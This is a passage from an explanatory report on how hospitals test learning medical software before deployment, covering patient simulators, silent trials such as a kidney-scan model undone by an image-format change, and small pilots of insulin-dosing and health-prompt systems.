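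In *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016) used UVA/Padova to test an algorithm while it was learning. Each virtual patient had four days of standard treatment. The algorithm then took over and made daily adjustments to the background insulin rate and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. To make the test harder, the researchers added errors of up to 50% to the patients' meal estimates and varied their insulin sensitivity at dawn and during exercise.

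Under these conditions, virtual children spent 1.4% of the time with low glucose, compared with 19.5% on standard treatment, but their time with high glucose rose from 4.6% to 21.2%. The share of time in the healthy range hardly changed (76% and 77%), so that figure alone would not have shown the trade-off. The trade-off may be a good one, since low glucose is more immediately dangerous, but a hospital would want to know about it before treating the first patient.

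The results cover only the last five days of a 14-day test, after a five-day training phase. Patients in a live test would have to go through the training phase too. The researchers also excluded two virtual children whose glucose fluctuated excessively and, in one test, two of 100 virtual adults whose glucose had fallen below 2.2 mmol/L before the algorithm took over. They argued that a real study would have excluded those adults as well. Even if so, a ward using the system would still need a plan for such patients.

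### A drug trial replayed in 2014

*Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) describes an early bandit simulation that drew its outcomes from a real trial instead of modelling physiology. The 2001–2002 trial compared buprenorphine-naloxone with clonidine for opioid addiction. Among in-patients, treatment succeeded for 59 of the 77 (77%) given buprenorphine-naloxone and 8 of the 36 (22%) given clonidine.

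Each simulated trial had 360 patients who arrived over 30 weeks. When the algorithm chose a drug, the program copied the outcome of a randomly selected real patient who had received that drug. The algorithm received the outcome two weeks later, after making about 24 more decisions. The researchers ran each method 1,000 times.

An equal split produced 154 successes on average, and four bandit methods produced 228 to 241. Kuleshov and Precup concluded that adaptive allocation would have treated at least 50% more patients successfully, and that the delay had done little harm. Both conclusions need some qualification. The real trial had assigned two patients to the better drug for every one on clonidine. At the simulation's success rates of about 69% and 17%, that design would have produced about 185 successes, so the bandits' advantage over it was 23% to 30%.

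The delay did little harm because the drugs were so different. The formula that gives 353 patients per dose for the ward gives about ten per drug here, so a learner could wait for results.

A simulation that copies real patients' outcomes also can't show harms that none of those patients had. If a drug kills one patient in 200, there is an 83% chance that none of 36 patients dies from it. The simulated trial would then contain no such deaths, however many times the researchers ran it.

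### What the LowSalt4Life 2 simulations settled

LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a phone detects its owner arriving at a restaurant or grocery shop, a learning algorithm sets the probability of sending a reminder. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* describes how the team made its main choices.

The team wanted to reward low-salt choices but had no practical way to measure them within minutes. Asking participants each time would have been a burden, and the answers might have been missing or wrong. The team therefore rewarded the algorithm when a participant opened the app within 30 minutes. They recognised that this might work less well later in the study, because someone who had learned to avoid salt might no longer need the app. The algorithm could then learn to send too few reminders.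 The team accepted this risk partly because frequent reminders are also a burden.

The team planned the timing of updates expecting each participant to make only two to four shop or restaurant visits a week. Monthly updates would have required too much computing, so the algorithm updated each participant's rule two and four months after they joined.

The algorithm needed rules for missing data. If the phone failed to record the weather, for example, the algorithm treated "unknown" as another weather category. A study that began in summer would have no data on cold days when winter came, so the algorithm could use the probability for the nearest category with data, such as "cool".

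The team made all these choices by judgement. The simulations compared only three versions of the statistical model. A simple one assumed that reminders work equally well in every situation, a complicated one let their effect vary with many combinations of circumstances, and the trial's version became more complex as data accumulated. When circumstances didn't change the effect of a reminder, the simple model had the lowest regret and the trial's version came between the other two. When circumstances mattered a great deal, the simple model had much higher regret than the others, and the trial's version did about as well as the complicated one. The complicated model took more than 14 days per simulation, so the team ran it on only five artificial datasets in each setting.

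This is good support for the trial's model as a compromise. But the simulated participants' enrolment patterns and visit times were based on data from the trial itself, so the published simulations could not have guided the design before the trial began. They also scored each model on whether people opened the app, so they could not test whether opening it leads anyone to eat less salt.

### When the ward's results arrive 30 days late

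Leaving a small detail out of a simulator can matter, as with the delay before outcomes are known in the ward's procedure of alternating doses for 40 patients. In the simulator, each outcome is known before the next patient arrives. If doctors on the real ward can judge success only after 30 days, and the ward treats 200 patients a year, about 16 more people will start treatment before each result is known.

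When the 41st patient arrives, the system has 24 results, 12 for each dose, instead of 40. This raises the chance that it settles on dose A from 25% to 31%. The software would show no error because it has run exactly as programmed. If nobody revisited the choice, a ward that settled on A would have 20 extra failures a year.

If the designers know about the delay, they can fix the problem by making the system keep alternating until all 40 results are in. About eight of the 16 patients treated during the wait would then get A, which would cause less than one extra failure on average.

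A delay is more dangerous when the system relies on results to stop a harmful treatment. Suppose the system withdraws a dose after two severe reactions, and a blood test reveals each reaction only at 30 days. In a simulator that returns results immediately, the dose is withdrawn before a third patient is harmed. On the ward, 16 more patients start treatment before the second result arrives, and 12 of them might get the dose. If it causes a reaction in one patient in ten, about one more severe reaction is likely. Kuleshov and Precup built a delay into their simulation because the original trial had one. A hospital would have to measure its own delays to do the same.

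### Digital twins and other recent tests

Much recent work with simulated patients tests systems that have already finished learning. Frost and colleagues trained fixed policies on simulated records and then tried them on 30 virtual patients. Meincke and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, an off-the-shelf language model, on four emergencies in software that medical schools use for training. The virtual patients could get worse while test results were pending. The model did as well as or better than medical students at completing the cases, based on over 14,000 student attempts, but it communicated less with the patients. The model did not learn during the test, so the result is not evidence about a learning procedure.

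*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an algorithm as it learned to dose insulin for three simulated patients, in five runs of 2,000 episodes each. If an episode lasted a day, one run would take a real patient more than five years. The algorithm might still be useful if it did most of its learning in a simulator, but a hospital would need to know how much of that learning carried over to real patients.

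The system in *DiabAgent* falls between a locked model and an online-learning one. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the system keeps a record of each simulated person and uses it in later decisions. Such a system could pass every check for a locked model and still treat the same person differently a month later.

Its developers also plan to build digital twins, which are models of how individual patients respond, from glucose sensor and device records. The agent would practise on each twin, and the developers would refine both as new readings arrived. They propose to check each twin against records not used to build it, which would show whether it can predict the person's glucose under their usual treatment. The check would be weaker evidence of how the person would respond to a much larger dose, because their records may contain no example of one.

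### What simulation can rule out

Simulation is most useful for finding failures that are rare or would be unethical to provoke in people. Examples in *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* include sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, lost communication and unannounced meals. Simulation is also fast. *Diabetes Technology* reports that the UVA/Padova simulator runs a day of treatment in under two seconds, so a year for all 300 virtual patients would take about two and a half days. If a controller repeatedly causes dangerously low blood sugar in simulation, its developers have a strong reason to change it before a live test.

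Failing in simulation does not always mean a controller is bad, because simulated conditions can be harder than real ones as well as easier. Kovatchev and colleagues described their simulated sensor errors as close to a worst case. But accepting a bad controller is the worse mistake, because it can kill a patient, while rejecting a good one sets its developers back some time.

Success in simulation cannot confirm that a system is safe or beneficial in people. Kovatchev and colleagues called simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that controllers also need tests in living animals before human trials, because simulations cannot include every disturbance that occurs in a real test. The FDA's 2008 decision shows that regulators don't always require animal tests, and the later discovery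 about low glucose shows why the first human trials still needed close supervision.

A proof of concept can also test the simulator. If the ward alternates between the two doses for 40 patients and the simulator's success rates of 60% and 70% are right, about 26 patients should do well, and the chance that fewer than 20 would is only about 2%. A result that low would suggest that real patients respond worse than simulated ones, and the hospital should then recheck every limit and stopping rule it tuned in the simulator.

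## What does a silent trial show, and what does it miss?

A silent trial runs a system on current patients while hiding its output from those who treat them. Unlike a simulator, it needs no assumptions about how patients respond, and the data arrive late, incomplete or in the wrong format just as they would in live use. This makes it a good test of whether software works in a particular hospital. It can't show whether patients would do better on the software's advice, because nobody follows the advice. An online-learning system also can't learn from choices that nobody carries out.

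### Running a model beside 42 intensive-care beds

*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) is a protocol for a silent trial in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, and it reports no results. Every minute, the model uses the last ten minutes of signals from the bedside monitors, such as heart rate and oxygen level, to update its estimate of each child's risk of deteriorating. The team planned to run it for six months, long enough to include some rare events and up to 1,200 patients.

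Bedside monitors send data in different formats, with gaps, duplicates and noise, so the team built software to clean and align the signals before they reach the model. In a test, half the messages got through within 4.6 seconds, but one in ten took more than a minute.

Checking the predictions is difficult because hospitals don't record "deterioration" as a single event. The team had trained the model on cardiac arrests. If the model gives a high risk and no arrest follows, it may have been wrong, or the staff may have prevented the arrest. The protocol therefore compares the model with clinicians' judgement. Medical trainees who work on the unit, but aren't responsible for patients while they take part, follow four steps:

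1. Scan a code at the bed, which ensures that they are there to assess the child.
2. Enter their own estimate of the risk.
3. Reveal the model's estimates over time.
4. Drag the latest estimate to where they think it belongs, and write down why.

The trainees give their own estimate first because seeing the model's might influence it. Comparing their estimates before and after they see the model's also shows how much a prediction sways a clinician, which a trial that hid the output from everyone could not show. The ethics board waived the requirement for patients' consent because the trial would not change their care and asking each patient would have been impracticable.

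Many silent trials are simpler. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London. Software predicted the length of each stay on admission, and researchers later compared the stored predictions with what happened in 1,052 admissions. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes software in Amsterdam that runs silently every morning and estimates each heart outpatient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned admission within two years. Researchers may have to wait the full two years to check a prediction, much longer than for a hospital stay.

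### When staff must hear about a danger

Hiding the output becomes hard to justify if showing it might save someone's life. The Toronto protocol gives no rule for when an evaluator must alert the treating team. A trainee who saw a steeply rising risk for a child whose doctors seemed unconcerned would have to decide alone whether to alert them.

Passing every alert to staff would overwhelm them, and the trial would no longer be silent. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used AI to look for missed findings in 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. The software flagged 5,289. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor cut these to 47 in under five hours, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant, or one for every 151 flags. The study used old X-rays, but a silent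 trial could use the same two-step review. A clinician outside the treating team would check each alert quickly and call the ward only about those they confirmed.

Before the first patient arrives, the dosing ward should write a rule for when the reviewer calls the doctor. The reviewer might call if the record shows an allergy to the drug, or a dangerous kidney result that nobody has opened, because any doctor would act on those facts. A disagreement over dose A or B should not trigger a call, since nobody yet knows which is better. Each call changes the patient's care, so the researchers need to log it and analyse those patients separately.

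An independent committee also needs the power to end the silent trial if the hidden alerts prove accurate and staff could act on them. In the earlier example of 100 flagged patients, hiding the flags would have led to 30 more deteriorations.

### The kidney model that flagged every scan

Hydronephrosis is swelling of a kidney that isn't draining properly. Some infants recover without treatment, while others need surgery. Doctors follow these infants with repeated ultrasound scans and sometimes with painful tests that involve radiation. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model meant to identify from a scan which infants would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past scans left out of training. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases above non-cases, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

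From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new scans while doctors treated the infants without seeing its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50 on 523 kidney scans from 150 patients. The model flagged every kidney as needing surgery at the threshold the team had chosen.

The team found three differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. The share of obstructed kidneys that were on the right had risen from 36% to 42%. The old images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. The researchers then tried correcting for these differences:

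| Correction | AUC on the new scans |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Give the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney | 0.51 |
| Save the new images as JPEG files | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.85 |

Kwong and colleagues discuss all three shifts, but the change in file format accounts for nearly all of the fall. Saving an image as a JPEG discards some detail and leaves faint patterns, which the model may have learned to rely on.

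These scans were no longer an independent test once the team had used them to find the fault. The researchers added them to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans. The AUC was 0.91 with age and side included and 0.92 without, which is much better evidence that the repair had worked. The model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't have surgery. Surgery was also an imperfect outcome measure, because whether an infant has it depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

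The original test could not have exposed the fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images. Only data from the clinic's current routine could have exposed it. On the dosing ward, a similar fault might affect creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are weak. Some laboratories report it in µmol/L and others in mg/dL, and 200 µmol/L is about 2.3 mg/dL. Software designed for µmol/L but given values in mg/dL would treat every patient as having excellent kidneys.

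A silent trial could reveal this before the software influenced anyone's dose. The fault would be easier to trace in a locked model, which would repeat the same mistake. A learning system would keep updating from the wrong numbers, so its mistakes would change from week to week.

### What 75 silent trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which Tikhomirov and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in 2026, identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Those 75 came from 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running silent trials in pathology. The great majority reported AUC and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the software's output against what clinicians on site found to be true, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. Researchers also paid less attention to the views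 of patients and staff, and to how people would use the system.

The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. Researchers used different names for them and gave different reasons for running them. El Arab and colleagues likewise concluded that methods vary and are not standardised. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov criticised some trials for using measures with no clinical value. A more useful measure for a warning system would be how often its alerts come before staff have recognised the problem, as *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes.

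Checking a silent trial's output takes time and money. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran AI silently for two months on 13,802 X-rays from seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. That was too short to find out which patients had lung cancer. They assumed that 1% did, which avoided expensive checking. To measure how many cancers the software would catch, they used 1,282 past patients with known cancer.

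The silent trial gave the hospitals enough information to decide which findings should move an X-ray up the queue. A short list of findings would have prioritised 11% of the new X-rays and 91% of the past cancers, while a long list would have prioritised 38% and 97%. The hospitals chose a list in between, which would have prioritised 22% and 96%. But the trial could not show whether the software had found the cancers among current patients.

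### Should silent trials be mandatory?

Project CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance on silent trials, wants to require hospitals to run one before they adopt an AI tool. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, argues that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, and a silent trial can reveal this at little risk to patients. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden draws on experience at the Toronto hospital to call the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard". If many models fail at this stage and their developers don't publish the results, the 75 published studies probably give too favourable a picture.

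CANAIRI also wants silent trials to cover more. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that a silent trial can test data security, alert thresholds, fairness to local patients and fit with staff routines, among other things.

One objection to silent trials is the resources they require. Kwong and colleagues write that a trial needs enough patients, AI expertise, data storage, regular meetings between clinicians and researchers, and a clinical expert who can secure funding. A small hospital may have none of these. McCradden replies in Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) that considering more of these issues at the start reduces research waste. That is persuasive for a hospital that would otherwise pay to install a failing model, but it doesn't help one that lacks the resources to run the trial.

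Another objection is that silent trials cause delay. DCRI (2026), a clinical research institute at Duke University, reported from a meeting on AI in clinical trials that failing to separate low-risk from high-risk uses leads to excessive validation, late adoption and long pilots. The complaint mainly concerned low-risk tools, such as software that drafts documents, so it supports exempting those tools from silent trials, but not dosing software.

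On the dosing ward, waiting would do little harm. A six-month silent trial would cover 100 patients. If doctors split these evenly between the doses, and the system would have given everyone B from the first day, the delay would mean five fewer successes. A real system would start out uncertain about which dose was better, so the loss would be smaller. Requiring a silent trial therefore seems reasonable for software that influences treatment, provided that the requirement specifies what to check. Otherwise a developer could meet it by reporting an AUC.

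### When the hidden system and the doctor disagree

*STEP* defines a silent trial as a test of a frozen system, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* also recommends running the locked model. An online-learning system could keep updating during a silent trial, but on the dosing ward it would receive outcome data only for the doses that doctors chose.

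Suppose the hidden system recommends treatment B for all 200 patients in a year, and doctors give B to 120 of them. The system and the doctors agree on 60% of patients, and the outcome of the system's choice is known only for those 120.

The 120 are not a random sample, because the doctors selected them. As in the earlier example, 50 of the 200 look very ill in a way that the record doesn't capture, and B is ten points better than A both for them (40% against 30%) and for the others (80% against 70%). The results depend on which patients the doctors choose for B:

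| Who gets B | Success where system and doctor agree | Success where they disagree | Success if everyone got B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 very ill patients and 70 others | 76 of 120 (63%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| None of the very ill patients and 120 others | 96 of 120 (80%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

If doctors give B to the very ill, patients seem to do better when the doctor disagrees with the system. If they give it only to healthier patients, disagreement seems to lead to much worse results. In both cases the ward has 132 successes, and following the system would have added eight. The weighting analysts use on past records can't correct either error, because the record doesn't include the doctors' reason for choosing B.

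In a silent trial, the system may often look better than it is. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) proposes a silent trial of a policy for treating sepsis. In past records, the policy agreed with clinicians more often in mild cases than in severe ones. The paper cites this as a sign that such a trial is realistic, but it also means the trial would provide the least evidence about the sickest patients, for whom the policy's advice differs most from usual care.

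Clinicians may also rarely agree with the system. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) examined another sepsis policy and looked for surprising recommendations. In one group of 632 similar cases, clinicians had chosen the policy's preferred treatment 6 times. At that rate, a silent trial would need about 100 such cases to record the result of the system's choice once.

For treatments on a continuous scale, researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement. *Reinforcement Learning Assisted Oxygen Therapy for COVID-19 Patients Under Intensive Care* (2021) counted the system and the doctors as agreeing if their oxygen flow rates were less than 10 litres a minute apart. When the rates were further apart, the researchers had to predict the outcome with a statistical model. A wider margin counts more cases as agreement, including some where the treatment differed noticeably from the recommendation.

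In live use, an online-learning system could draw doses at random, so that doctors' choices wouldn't determine which patients get which dose. In a silent trial, the draw doesn't affect treatment. If the system draws dose A and the doctor gives dose B, the outcome is another result for B. The stored action probability doesn't help correct for the doctors' choices, because it is the chance that the system would recommend a dose, not the chance that the patient would receive it.

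The system could instead learn from every outcome, attributing each one to the dose the doctor gave. If doctors gave B to the very ill, the system would record 63% for B and 70% for A. It would then gradually switch to A, the worse dose, even with the software working correctly. The hospital should therefore discard what the system learned during a silent trial and start live use from the original policy, unless it has good evidence that doctors' choices were close to random.

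### Which parts of the learning loop a silent trial can test

| Part of the loop | What a silent trial can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's features | Whether the data are complete, correct and on time | How doctors' responses to the advice will change the data |
| Calculate the odds and draw a dose | Whether the odds stay within their limits and the database stores them | What exploration would reveal |
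| Give the dose and record the outcome | Whether the record matches what happened | Whether doctors accept the advice, and how patients do on it |
| Turn the outcome into a reward | How many outcomes are late or missing | Whether pursuing the reward helps patients |
| Update the policy | Whether updates run, and whether staff can undo them | Whether updates improve treatment |

A silent trial may be most useful to the ward for finding missing outcomes. Over six months, a nurse could compare 100 patients' charts with the database. If doctors gave B to 60 of them and 40% of B's successes went unrecorded because of early discharges, as in the earlier example, the nurse would find about 17 missing successes. The hospital could then arrange follow-up calls before a live system learned from the incomplete data. When an outcome takes months, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring an earlier one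 that is correlated with it.

The ward could also run two copies of its software on the same live data, with one locked at the starting policy while the other learned. Engineers could then see how much each update changed the odds and practise reversing a bad one. The Toronto team designed its system so that several models can share a live data feed in this way.

None of this shows how the advice would change care on the ward. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* leaves usability, reasons for overriding the software and effects on decisions to a later pilot. It leaves patient outcomes to a study with a comparison group. The advice can also change the data a learning system uses, because doctors who see it may give B to different patients, order fewer tests or watch some patients more closely. Updates after launch will be the first to use data that the system has influenced.

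Even simple technical problems may appear only in live use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language-model tool that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. After launch, observers found that slow systems were delaying its feedback for many clinicians, which earlier testing had not revealed.

Penda also kept the tool running silently for clinicians in the comparison group and logged the alerts they would have seen. During a live test, the dosing ward could similarly record the dose the system would have chosen for each patient treated by doctors alone, then check whether those doctors had started to copy the system's choices.

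## What have small pilots on people shown?

Small pilots have shown that hospital doctors will accept insulin doses suggested by software, and that an online-learning system can keep running on people's phones for months despite repeated faults. But the insulin software in the best-known hospital pilots didn't learn from the patients it treated, and the systems that learned from whole groups of people chose messages rather than drugs. A few devices do learn from the patients they treat, but about one patient at a time.

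### What makes a task suitable for a pilot

A good first task for an online-learning system produces outcomes quickly and often. Insulin changes blood glucose within hours, and a finger-prick test can measure the change. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, made two decisions a day for each of 79 people over 70 days, a total of 11,060. The dosing ward treats 200 patients a year and makes one decision for each, so it would need about 55 years to reach that number.

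The task should also have few possible actions. In a pilot with 40 patients and two doses, about 20 patients can try each dose. With the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, only one or two patients could try each combination.

Mistakes should be reversible. A badly timed reminder is a nuisance, and staff can usually correct low glucose with sugar if they notice it early, but they can't undo a brain bleed caused by too much blood thinner.

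The last requirement is a safe default for when the software fails. A reminder app can send nothing, and the dosing ward can give its usual dose. A safe default is harder to find for an insulin pump, because switching it off leaves a person with type 1 diabetes without insulin, which can make them dangerously ill within hours.

Even when a task meets all four conditions, a hospital may learn little from it about what matters most to patients. For example, five days of glucose readings can't show whether a dosing system prevents blindness or kidney failure years later.

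### RL-DITR: insulin doses for 16 patients

RL-DITR suggests insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. The software has a patient model, which predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and a policy, which chooses the dose and was trained on those predictions. Training rewarded the policy for good predicted glucose and penalised it for departing from the doses doctors had given.

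Both the reward and the patient model had weaknesses. The reward ran from 1 for ideal glucose down to −1, and every reading below 3.9 mmol/L scored −1, so a mild low of 3.8 counted the same as 1.8, a level that can make a patient lose consciousness. The patient model's predictions were wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average, and the whole target range, 3.9 to 10, is only about 6 mmol/L wide. Keeping the policy close to doctors' doses gave some protection against both problems.

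The team tested the software in three steps before the trial:

1. Fifteen doctors and the software each suggested doses for 40 past patients, and three specialists agreed on reference doses. The software differed from the reference by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
2. For 40 cases from another hospital, specialists compared the software's plan with the treating doctor's without knowing which was which. They preferred the software's plan 64% of the time, and 66% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.
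3. Doctors reviewed 40 of the software's plans at the bedside and decided whether to use them. In a repeat review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%.

In the third step, the doctors saw the plans and could act on them, so it wasn't a silent trial. It did show whether the software worked with live hospital records and whether doctors would use it, before the team began measuring its effect on patients.

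In the trial, 16 inpatients received insulin according to the software's advice for up to five days. Doctors could reject any recommendation, and they adopted 90.2% of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, while time below it stayed at just over 1%. No patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

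Wang and colleagues name one version of the software, 1.0, and describe no updates during the trial. The policy was therefore almost certainly locked, meaning that one patient's results didn't change how the software would treat the next. It suggested different doses as new readings came in, but a locked policy can do that too.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the software. The patients might have improved anyway, because they had come into hospital to get their glucose under control, they ate standard meals, and staff checked their glucose seven times a day. To decide how many patients to enrol, the researchers assumed that doctors adjusting the insulin would lower average glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11, and it fell by 2.5 mmol/L with the software's advice.

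The trial's small size also limits the safety result. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as about 17%. The trial was a good proof of concept because it showed that the software could run on a ward, doctors would use it and it caused no obvious disaster, but it gave hospitals no reason to prefer the software to a competent doctor.

### A randomised trial of a different system

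Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, added the missing control group. At three Shanghai hospitals, they randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses from software called iNCDSS or from senior specialists. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time in the software group and 73.6% in the specialists' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the software to 8.0 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the software met their standard for being no worse.

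The randomised trial's *Study protocol* describes a simpler model than RL-DITR, one that learned to mimic senior doctors' doses from records made between 2013 and 2018. The trial's result therefore doesn't confirm the one for RL-DITR, although some of the same researchers worked on both systems. The randomised trial was published later, but most of its recruitment took place before the RL-DITR trial began. Neither the protocol nor the published results describe any updates during the randomised trial, so its model was almost certainly locked as well.

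Software that copies senior specialists could be very useful in a hospital that has none. But a trial in which it matches them can't show whether software could discover a better treatment. The copying may also explain why doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, since many may have been doses they would have chosen anyway.

The protocol includes a safeguard that a learning system could use. If a patient's glucose went above 20 mmol/L or below 3.0, two independent chief physicians reviewed the software's plan. If they disagreed, the patient left the study and doctors took over dosing. A learning system would have to keep the glucose reading that triggered the review. Otherwise it would lose the outcomes of its worst decisions, and its doses would look safer than they were.

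Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials, including this one. None reported an increase in severe low glucose. The systems were too different for the reviewers to combine the results, and some trials were tiny. In one, six adults each spent a week on a controller whose neural network copied the doses of an older controller. The review groups fixed and adaptive software together, so its favourable conclusion about safety doesn't establish that learning during use is safe.

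### Systems that adapt to one patient at a time

Software can tailor treatment to a patient without learning during use. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore and colleagues (2014) tested software that adjusted the dose of propofol, a sedative, in 15 healthy volunteers to keep a score calculated from their brain waves near a target. The software had learned its dosing policy on simulated patients, and the policy appears to have stayed fixed during the volunteer study. The software was more accurate and stable than other controllers in published results, but the study had no control group.

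Propofol suits a pilot because its effect shows within minutes and wears off soon after the infusion stops. The volunteers were also easier to treat than surgical patients, because surgery causes pain and blood loss, which can change how much of the drug a person needs.

CURATE.AI does learn during use, but only about the patient it is treating. It fits a curve to that person's own doses and responses:

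response = *a* + *b* × dose + *c* × dose²

The curve has three unknown numbers, so the software needs results from at least three different doses. Suppose that 2, 3 and 4 mg of a drug produce blood levels of 5, 7 and 8 in one patient. The curve through those points is −2 + 4.5 × dose − 0.5 × dose². If the target level is 7.6, the software suggests about 3.5 mg, then refines the curve after the next blood test. Zarrinpar and colleagues (2016) tested an early version of this method on a drug that prevents rejection after a liver transplant. Levels stayed closer to target in the four patients dosed this way than in four whose doctors chose the doses as usual, but groups this small provide only preliminary evidence.

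The strongest evidence comes from the iLet, an insulin pump controller for people with type 1 diabetes. It starts with only the user's weight, then keeps adjusting its background, correction and mealtime doses as it learns how that person responds. A 13-week randomised trial, published in 2022, tested the device in 326 people aged 6 to 79. Average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% in people who continued their usual treatment. Severe low glucose was somewhat more frequent with the iLet, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The FDA cleared the device in 2023.

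Live learning on a drug has therefore been properly tested at least once, with the iLet. Each user's device starts with the same software and learns separately, which avoids one of the main difficulties of testing a learning system. The trial's 219 users provided 219 runs of the learning procedure, whereas the dosing ward would provide only one.

Adapting to one person works only when the same person needs many similar decisions. It wouldn't help the dosing ward choose a starting dose, because the system would make only one decision for each patient, before it had any results from that patient.

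Automated insulin delivery is now reaching hospital wards. ADA Meeting News reports on AIDING, a US trial that randomly assigned patients outside intensive care to automated delivery or to injections guided by a glucose sensor. These systems can change the insulin dose every few minutes, but a hospital still has to ask whether the system changes its dosing rule or applies a fixed rule to new readings.

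### How Oralytics chose its prompts

Oralytics is one of the best-documented tests of live learning from a group of patients. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-person pilot of an early version in spring 2023. The finished version ran in the main trial from September 2023 to July 2024. The team planned for about 70 participants and enrolled 79, with roughly five joining every two weeks. Each received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing.

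Before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. A prompt might announce a small prize, ask a question or comment on recent brushing. The reward was the quality of brushing, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for sending prompts too often, because a prompt that works today can make people more likely to ignore the next one.

The algorithm based each decision on the time of day, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that time, and whether they had opened the app the day before. It used these to estimate how much a prompt would improve the reward, and how uncertain that estimate was.

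If a prompt's estimated gain is 5 seconds, with a standard error of 5 seconds, the chance that it helps at all is about 84%, and ordinary Thompson sampling would send it with that probability. Oralytics used a smoother version, which averaged a curve over the plausible gains. The curve rises gradually from a lower limit to an upper one, so a small change in the estimate could not cause a sudden jump in the probability of sending a prompt.

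The limits kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1, so that the system kept exploring and researchers could later compare sending a prompt with not sending one. The limits didn't restrict the total number of prompts, so staff checked each day whether anyone was getting too many or too few.

Every Sunday the algorithm updated one shared model using everybody's data. The team had considered a separate model for each person, but 140 decisions per person seemed too few to learn from. After the trial, Trella, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation built from the trial's data (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, 2024). Good brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models. The researchers concluded that sharing had been worthwhile, but 0.3 seconds is a very small advantage.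 The better argument for sharing is that it let new participants benefit from what the algorithm had already learned.

### Fallbacks, alerts and faults

Each morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days in case the phone lost its connection or the server crashed. It used the latest data to plan the first day. For the following two weeks, it used the last known brushing score and assumed that the person hadn't opened the app. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. If a new schedule failed to arrive, the phone kept using the old one.

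The software had two other fallbacks. If it couldn't build a proper schedule, it made one with a 50% chance of a prompt each time. If data for an update were missing or malformed, it stored them but left them out of the update.

The team also sorted faults into three grades:

| Grade | What it meant in Oralytics | A similar fault on the dosing ward |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants could get far too many or too few prompts, or the database could fail to save essential data | The system recommends a dose that isn't on the permitted list |
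| Yellow | The algorithm couldn't learn or personalise properly, but a fallback was working | A kidney result is missing, so the patient gets the usual dose |
| Green | Researchers had to record the problem for later analysis | One patient's outcome arrives after the update |

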